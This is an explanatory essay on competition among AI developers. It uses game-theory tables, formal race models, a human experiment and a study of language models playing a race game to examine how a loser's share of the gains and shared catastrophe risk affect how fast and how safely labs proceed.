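# Restraining Competition in AI Development and Protecting Those Who Fall Behind

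## The race, the prize and the people left behind

An AI race is a competition in which companies or countries gain by reaching more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. The competitors may be start-ups seeking customers or governments seeking military advantage. They are in a race if they gain more by coming first than second, even if they don't think of themselves as racing. The competitor with the most capable system at a given time is the leader, and those behind it are laggards.

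Most business races do little harm. A phone maker that rushes out a bad handset loses money, and its customers go to rivals. Powerful AI may differ because a developer that rushes could build something nobody can control, and the damage would reach far beyond its own customers. Developers that move fast get the rewards of speed, but everyone shares the danger. The worst outcome is what theorists of such races call a catastrophe, an event that destroys everything of value to the winner and losers alike.

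### Who falls behind

Lagging developers are the easiest to picture. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier (the most capable models in existence) as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That leaves Meta, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and dozens of Chinese companies with their own models behind. For a company, value mostly means profit and the share price that anticipates it. This matters just as much to the leaders. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Connor Martin, Council on Foreign Relations) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Investors' likely reaction gave them a reason not to slow down, even if they wanted to.

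A lagging country, most obviously China, has more than money at stake. The Chinese government has to put security ahead of income and influence over other states, because a rival with better AI might break into its networks or outmatch its army. A company that loses the race can license the winner's model and go on selling software, but a government will be reluctant to rely for its defence on AI from a state it fears.

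Workers, ordinary citizens and whole countries without an AI industry never entered the race. A clerk in Ohio belongs to this group even though the United States leads. These people may gain a great deal from AI, such as cheaper medicine, but they cannot win the race, and they are vulnerable to displacement, which is the loss of income, influence or control because AI systems or their owners take over a person's role. Their survival is at stake just as much as the developers' is, yet the developers do not need their consent to continue.

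Some of these losses are easier to compensate than others because some are losses of absolute value (what one has) and others are losses of relative value (one's share of the whole). Suppose a country's income doubles while the world's grows tenfold. The country is twice as rich, but its share of the world economy has fallen to a fifth of what it was. Only the doubling matters for buying food and medicine, but the smaller share may matter more for deterring an invasion or outbidding foreigners for land. Cash can compensate a shareholder for lost profit almost perfectly, but it is a poor substitute for security, which depends on how one's strength compares with a rival's.

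### What the winner gets and what the loser keeps

The prize is the extra value that only the winner gets. The loser's share is the value an actor still has after someone else wins. If the winner ends up with 100 and the loser with nothing, the prize is 100. If they end up with 60 and 40, the prize is 20 and losing is tolerable.

Can anyone slow the race, and is anything of value left for those who lose it? These questions are linked because a competitor that expects to keep almost nothing if it loses has a strong reason to race harder.

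A small example from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows the connection. Two evenly matched developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace (advance more slowly than they could, so that safety work keeps up) or to rush. The AI they are building is worth 100, and the winner takes all of it. If both do the same thing, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, that one wins. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pace, 30% if one rushes and 50% if both rush. These numbers are all invented. Each cell gives A's average result and then B's.

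| Winner keeps 100, loser keeps 0 | B paces | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 45, 45 | 0, 70 |
| A rushes | 70, 0 | 25, 25 |

The 45 is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe times half of 100, and the 70 is a 70% chance times the full 100. If B paces, A gets 45 by pacing and 70 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets nothing by pacing and 25 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 25 each when they could have had 45 each by pacing. Both rushing is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because its only equilibrium leaves both developers worse off than joint restraint would. Each developer reaches this outcome by reasoning correctly from odds it knows exactly.

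Next, leave the odds and the total alone and change only the division, so that the winner keeps 60 and the loser 40.

| Winner keeps 60, loser keeps 40 | B paces | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 45, 45 | 28, 42 |
| A rushes | 42, 28 | 25, 25 |

Pacing is now the better choice for A whatever B does (45 against 42, and 28 against 25), which removes the dilemma without any bans or data centre inspections. With these numbers, pacing becomes the better choice once the loser keeps about 36 of the 100.

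This hopeful case depends on two assumptions that may fail. A and B must believe that the 40 will really arrive, and they must care about absolute value. If each cared only about its lead over the other, rushing alone would be worth 14 (a 70% chance of a lead of 20), pacing alone minus 14, and any tie zero, so both would rush however small the prize became. Worse, they would count a catastrophe as a tie. Presumably no real government thinks quite like that, but military planners come closer to it than shareholders do, so sharing the gains should calm companies more readily than states.

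### Danger as a common pool

Developers can move too fast even without a prize for winning. In a simple example, ten developers split a market equally, and each holds 100 unless a catastrophe happens. Rushing earns a developer 5 more but adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all ten.

| How many of the other nine rush | Own result if pacing | Own result if rushing |
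|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 102.9 |
| Four | 92 | 94.5 |
| All nine | 82 | 84 |

Rushing gives a developer a higher payoff in every row, so all ten rush and each ends up with 84 instead of 100. Fishermen who share a lake empty it for the same reason, because each keeps the whole of an extra catch but bears only a small share of the damage. The first developer to rush gains 2.9 and lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 2, or 18 in all. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the one who decides an externality. When the harm is a risk of catastrophe that a developer's speed imposes on others, it is a hazard externality.

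Equal shares don't prevent this, since the shares were equal from the start. A generous share for the loser weakens the motive to win, but it doesn't make a developer pay for the risk it puts on others. The table also omits most of the people affected. The clerk in Ohio and every country without an AI industry face the same two percentage points of risk, but they don't get the extra 5 and have no choice to make.

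### The employees' statement of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing, which they think the world lacks, but they did not demand a halt. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

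Signing carried little risk, since the text commits no company to anything and a slowdown that bound every rival would leave the leaders in front. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Still, it is significant that so many people who build these systems endorsed the claim that their own employers cannot safely be left to set the pace alone. By September several company heads were calling for a slowdown themselves. The statement addresses slowing the race but not who would keep what afterwards.

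Axios and Martin both call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, which may be too gloomy. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer rushes even when it is certain that its rival will pace, so reassurance doesn't help and only different payoffs would. But Martin describes companies unwilling to slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage", and for some companies assurance might be enough. If, in the table in which the winner takes everything, the chance of catastrophe rises to 60% when one developer rushes and 80% when both do, a lone rusher gets 40, less than the 45 it would get by pacing too. Both pacing is now a Nash equilibrium. Both rushing is also one, at 10 each, because a developer that paces alone still gets nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

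So which game a developer is in depends partly on its view of the danger. The difference between the games also explains why John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement. He hoped it would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge could tip the outcome of an assurance game, though it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

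### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

A leader who is far ahead can slow down and still lead, so the distance to the next competitor matters a great deal for restraint. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that states' incentives when they enter an agreement may depend sensitively on that distance.

American companies hold the top places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, which is the best of 74 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is just behind it at 60, according to the same firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order is not firm, since *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark built around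 commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance.

China's position is harder to judge. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Axios cited a test of front-end coding, which produces the parts of software that users see. The model looked much weaker at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack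 on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, putting most of the weight on private questions or answers, the top model's lead over the best in the open-weight class (models whose files anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. The best in that class was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the company had not yet released its files. Some developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, or the new tests may be harder and so produce a wider range of scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat every other model on one of the nine tests, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. The best-supported estimate of China's lag is still seven or eight months, though both measurements behind it are older than the autumn's models.

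The lag may be growing. Moonshot expects to take a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule restricting that access took effect on 19 November. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

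In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. All these figures may therefore be the wrong ones for anyone who wants the leaders to slow down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, made of domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A laggard that depends mostly on the leader's work would slow down when the leader did, while one that runs on its own resources would keep advancing and might overtake the leader.

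## How falling behind leads developers to take more risk

The examples so far fixed the odds of a catastrophe in advance and gave each developer only two options. Real developers can be more or less careful, and one that is behind may choose a different level of care from one that is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small model of that choice. Later researchers have extended the model, and two of them have tested a similar race with human participants.

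### A model in which each team chooses how safe to be

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first and wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with safety 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Losing teams never switch on an AI, so their precautions don't directly affect the danger.

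Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the loser gets nothing, so a rival's success is as bad for it as a catastrophe. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. Enmity need not involve hostility, since a company that would go bankrupt after losing has high enmity even towards a rival it admires.

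Suppose there are two teams, everyone knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. The leader picks a safety level s. If the laggard lets it win, the laggard expects (1 − e) × s, which is its share as loser times the chance that the leader's AI works. The laggard can also overtake, but it has to make up the whole gap by dropping precautions, so its own safety must be slightly below s − D. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − D. Overtaking pays if

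s − D > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because it would lose everything in a catastrophe. But any safety level above D/e makes it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake, so the leader chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason, because at that level the second team's gain from winning no longer outweighs the extra danger.

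*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which the laggard plans to be less careful than the leader. The laggard's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity, so with an enmity of 0.5 it plans to be half as careful. The laggard never wins in this version of the race, so its recklessness matters only as a threat, but that threat makes the leader choose a lower level of safety than it otherwise would.

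With a gap of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Loser's share | Leader's safety level | Chance of catastrophe | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The leader's capability and lead are the same in every row. Only the loser's share changes, and raising it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to zero. A laggard with a lot to lose won't risk it on a badly built AI, so the leader has no need to hurry. The leader's payoff also rises, from 0.2 to 1, even though it is given nothing extra.

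Small shares reduce the risk very little, however. Letting the loser keep 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 80% to 78%. In the table, raising the loser's share from zero to 50% lowers that chance by 20 percentage points, and raising it from 50% to 80% lowers it by another 60.

The table also assumes that the loser's share takes nothing from anyone else, when in practice someone has to provide it. If it comes out of the winner's prize, as in the earlier example where the winner kept 60 and the loser got 40, losing is a third worse than winning, so enmity is 1/3. The leader's safety level then rises to 0.6 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%. The leader's expected payoff is 60% of 60, or 36, compared with 20% of 100, or 20, if it kept everything. A selfish leader would therefore do better by giving away the 40, provided the laggard believed that the leader would do so.

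Under the formula, two exactly matched teams take no precautions at all, even if the loser would keep 99% of the winner's payoff, because whatever safety level one team picks, the other can win for certain by being slightly less careful. No real race is that sensitive to small differences in safety, which is a reason to distrust the formula's exact numbers.

### What rivals know about one another

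Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping precautions.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, μ/(e × n), again capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(e × (n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. Enmity, e, is in the denominator of both formulas. A larger loser's share reduces enmity, which makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous, whatever the teams know.

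The formulas give these chances of catastrophe:

| Race | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge if μ is large. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a dangerous winner appears only if every team is weak. When everything is public, danger arises when the second-place team is close behind the leader, which at large μ is more common than every team being weak. If μ is small and enmity is low, public knowledge is safer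 than private, as in the third row.

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, because it shrinks the leader's average lead and leaves it less room to be careful. With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

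### Luck, and the danger that losers create

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this rule so that luck also matters. In their version, a number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher-scoring team wins. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the original and again gives D/e.

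Adding luck to the model removes the strange result for matched teams. If two teams are equally capable and know it, their equilibrium safety level is 2/(m × e), capped at 1, where e is enmity. With m at 10, enmities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 give catastrophe chances of 80%, 60% and 0%, the same as for a gap of 0.2 without luck. So the effect of the loser's share doesn't depend on the original model's hair-trigger rule. If m is 2 or less, matched teams take every precaution at any enmity, since cutting corners would barely improve their chances of winning.

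Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated two states with an enmity of 0.9 and found public knowledge riskier than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Two states that discover they are close in a very decisive race both cut their precautions sharply. When luck matters more, openness mostly helps by showing weak laggards that they have little to gain from recklessness.

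The researchers' main example of the harm private knowledge can do is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a crash programme. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the theory that a country takes more risk when it thinks it is behind, but the researchers chose their cases to illustrate a finished model. The number of missiles a country builds is also a poor measure of how carefully it builds them.

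What AI companies know about one another's released models is close to the public case. An index that puts the best models of three companies within five points of one another shows each company that its rivals are near. They know much less about one another's unreleased work. If AI progress is now predictable enough that a little extra speed reliably wins, publishing such rankings could make the race more dangerous. If breakthroughs still depend heavily on luck, the rankings probably do more good than harm. Nobody has measured how reliably extra speed wins in AI (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues think people tend to believe m is higher when they expect fast, certain progress, which suggests that confident forecasts could themselves encourage corner-cutting.

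Armstrong's model also assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, which fits AI badly because a real company in second place also trains and releases powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend on both competitors and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows. Each competitor gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Losers also tend to be weaker and more reckless, and their choices now affect overall safety. In the matched race with m at 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 90% if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

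Enmity does more harm when a race is decisive or when both sides create the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk can then reach its maximum while enmity is still low. In these cases, the loser's share would have to be very large to make much difference.

### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

A developer that is hopelessly far behind may not bother to cut corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this possibility by modeling a race over time between two states. The states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can deploy a version of it or wait until they understand it better. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge runs a higher risk of disaster. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy it without danger.

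In the simplest case, the states are level. If both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. Suppose that deploying a cautious version now has a 10% chance of settling the race, including a 1% chance of disaster. Deploying reduces the expected loss from losing the race by a tenth, or e/20, but adds 0.01, since a disaster counts as a loss of 1. A state therefore gains by deploying only if enmity is above 0.2. If the loser would keep at least 80% of what the winner gets, both states can be content to wait, which removes the danger.

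A state that has fallen behind knows less than the leader, so it can compete only by deploying technology at the limit of what it understands. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard takes that risk if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. The race is then more dangerous than if the two states were level, because a laggard that caught up could compete with a version it understood better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak, it holds back, and the danger rises when it catches up.

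This changes the conclusion of D/e, in which a wider gap never increases the danger. Falling behind makes a competitor reckless only if it is still close enough to win and would lose a lot by not winning. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, and so could holding it back. Reducing enmity is more reliable, because in the model a larger loser's share never raises the overall risk, whichever state is ahead.

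Safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version available to them when each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage. A modest improvement in safety can therefore lead states to deploy a technology they would otherwise have avoided, which raises the total risk.

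### People in the same position

All these models assume that competitors calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step forward and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1, while against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

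The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Losers did not face this risk and kept what they had earned in the rounds.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers later added the 10% group, where the figure was 64%.

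The rules help explain why a maximum setback risk of 90% didn't deter people. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and each ends up with 59 units. If one of them switches to Unsafe once, that player wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and has an expected payoff of about 99 units. The same temptation is central to the Armstrong model, where being slightly less careful than a rival is enough to win. However, players didn't know which round would be the last or what the other would do.

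After finding no support for their main expectations, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, the coefficient for the rival's previous Unsafe move was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played Safe, in a race of about average distance, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the type of model they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore come from some pairs playing Unsafe more than others.

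The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. The table shows how the coefficient for being one step further ahead changes with the statistical model. A negative coefficient means that players chose Unsafe more often the further behind they were.

| Statistical model | Coefficient for position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Previous moves and position | 0.106 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
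| The same, plus the player's first move | 0.065 | above 0.1 |
| Effect of position allowed to vary with previous moves | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| The same, plus the player's first move | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Registered type of model, with a baseline for each pair | −0.286 | 0.064 |

Only one of the five estimates is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only barely. The three negative estimates apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the −0.296 becomes +0.170, so being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Race winners had played Unsafe more often than losers, as expected, since Unsafe is the faster move.

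The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that falling behind makes people take risks, and moderately good evidence that a rival's risky move does. The researchers did not assign positions at random, so neither pattern establishes a cause. They assumed that each extra step of distance has the same effect, so their model could easily miss the pattern that Stafford and colleagues predict, in which competitors who are slightly behind take more risk and those who are far behind give up.

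The experiment leaves open how people would race if a setback harmed everyone, as an AI catastrophe would. Its setback harmed only the winner, so a player had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness. The experiment also did not test the Armstrong model's central prediction, that people race less hard when losers keep more, because the loser's share hardly varied, at less than 20 units in a race of average length against a prize of 100.

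### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the game. They first reanalysed the human data and got almost identical coefficients, 0.606 for the rival's last move and −0.295 for position. The reanalysis confirms the arithmetic but adds no new evidence about people.

The seven language models behaved very differently. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people barely responded to whether it was 60% or 90%. Instructions had an even larger effect. In the models tested with them, changing the description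 of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

A player's position in the race had no consistent effect on how often it played Unsafe. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because choosing Unsafe moves a player faster in the game, so players that choose it often are more likely to be in the lead.

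It is also unclear how well the players understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better. However, none of the seven is among the leading models of late 2026, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

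In the human experiments, habitual risk-takers are also often ahead, which would tend to hide a real effect of falling behind. Giving one randomly chosen player a head start would separate the effect of position from that of players' habits. Changing the loser's payment in the same experiment would test whether a larger share makes the player who is behind more careful.

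## What sets the pace when no agreement exists

The models so far describe how careful a competitor will be. Developers also choose how fast to go, and a slower pace gives safety research time to catch up. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 focus on that choice. In one, by Li Gan, each AI company chooses a pace and keeps to it. In the other, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment. The models give different results for how rivalry affects restraint, mostly because of that difference.

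### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

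Progress accelerates because better models speed up research and compute doubles every six months. AI reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the second half in 3. Growing compute also makes it hard to slow down by much. A lab that halves its research share takes 22 months instead of 18, since it has more chips by the later stages.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using a model of a given capability, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Both parts shrink as researchers learn more about safety. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore helps by letting researchers learn more before the most dangerous models are built, but it also prolongs exposure to existing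 models.

The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in total hazard over the takeoff from one more month of delay. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When labs race at full speed, V is 8.3%, so if all of them delayed by a month, H would fall by about 0.083 and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. Further months are worth less, because a slower industry has already done most of the learning that makes delay useful.

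V can also be negative. If nobody learned anything about safety during the delay, the extra months would only prolong the exposure, and even a rule written by all the labs together would not slow them down. Anyone who doubts that safety research progresses much in a few months has a reason to reject the rest of the model.

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of some value and one of them also wins the prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k, and Gan sets k to 0.075. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

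Suppose N labs are moving at the same pace and one of them considers finishing a month sooner.

- It would collect its earnings a month earlier, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of winning would rise by k(N − 1)/N². The prize makes up a share p of the industry's total value, and the lab expects to get 1/N of that total, so the better odds raise the lab's expected value by a proportion k(N − 1)p/N.
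- The total hazard would rise by V/N, because the other labs have not changed their pace.

The lab speeds up until the added hazard cancels the gains, which happens when V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half the total value, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Finishing a month sooner raises a lab's expected value by only 2.75%. But because the lab controls only a third of the hazard, it accepts a pace at which a month's delay by everyone would be worth three times that gain.

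If a common rule sets one pace for every lab, they all arrive together. No lab can then win the prize by going faster, and a month's delay removes the full V instead of a third of it. The labs jointly do best by slowing down until V has fallen to r, or 0.25%.

Gan also considers labs that choose separately but compete for a prize whose winner doesn't depend on speed, as in a lottery. These labs stop at Nr, or 0.75%. The table adds another imaginary case, in which labs still compete for the prize but each counts all the hazard its own speed creates.

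| Situation | V at which labs stop | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the hazard they create | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately and speed wins nothing | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

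A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The takeoff would still end within six years, but only because compute would have grown almost 3,000-fold by then. Few governments or investors would accept so small a share. Gan also works out the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year. That rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, so limiting the delay to a year gives up most of the safety.

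Even the 6% reflects only the labs' interests, because the common rule in this model maximises their combined value. The rule leaves out everyone else's losses from a catastrophe and what patients and consumers lose while they wait for better AI. The right pace for people outside the race could therefore be slower or faster than the one this rule sets.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

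Competition for the prize could explain nearly all of the extra danger or well under half of it, depending on whether the contest is removed before or after labs start to count all the hazard they create. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when labs race and 6% under a common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, which closes 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. If labs count all the hazard first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the last 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

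Both figures are correct because the two causes multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share of the result. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize. Removing either cause would reduce capability research to about 3% of labs' compute or less. Gan gives 65%, the average of the figures for the two orders, as a compromise, but a policymaker should care more about the order in which policies could arrive. If nobody can make labs pay for the risk they create, the 91% figure applies to weakening the contest.

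Gan's inputs are more doubtful than the algebra. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are a forecasting group's judgments, taken from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group also estimates that government-enforced risk limits would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to fit how quickly safety research reduces risk. The growth of compute, the discount rate and the size of the prize are assumptions.

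Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses k to match. This choice makes the contest term supply whatever the other terms don't, so the model can't be evidence that real labs race for a prize. It does show that impatience and the hazard externality, which together supply only 0.75%, would not be enough to make labs move that fast in such a dangerous takeoff.

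Gan repeats the exercise with a lower level of danger, a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. If the chance of catastrophe were below about 12%, labs would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the surveys cover a wider range of futures than a full-speed takeoff. For someone who shares those estimates, the prize is a poor explanation of the race, and dividing it differently would do little to slow the labs.

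The takeoff might also be shorter than 18 months. If it would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of k leads labs to settle at half their compute. With k still at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of a year or less put all their compute into capability research, except the 5% for safety.

Gan varies the size of the prize while keeping k fixed, and the results can be restated in terms of the loser's share. When the prize is half the industry's value, a losing lab has a quarter as much as the winner.

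| Loser keeps, compared with the winner | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 8% | 49% |
| 100% | 0.33% | 12% |

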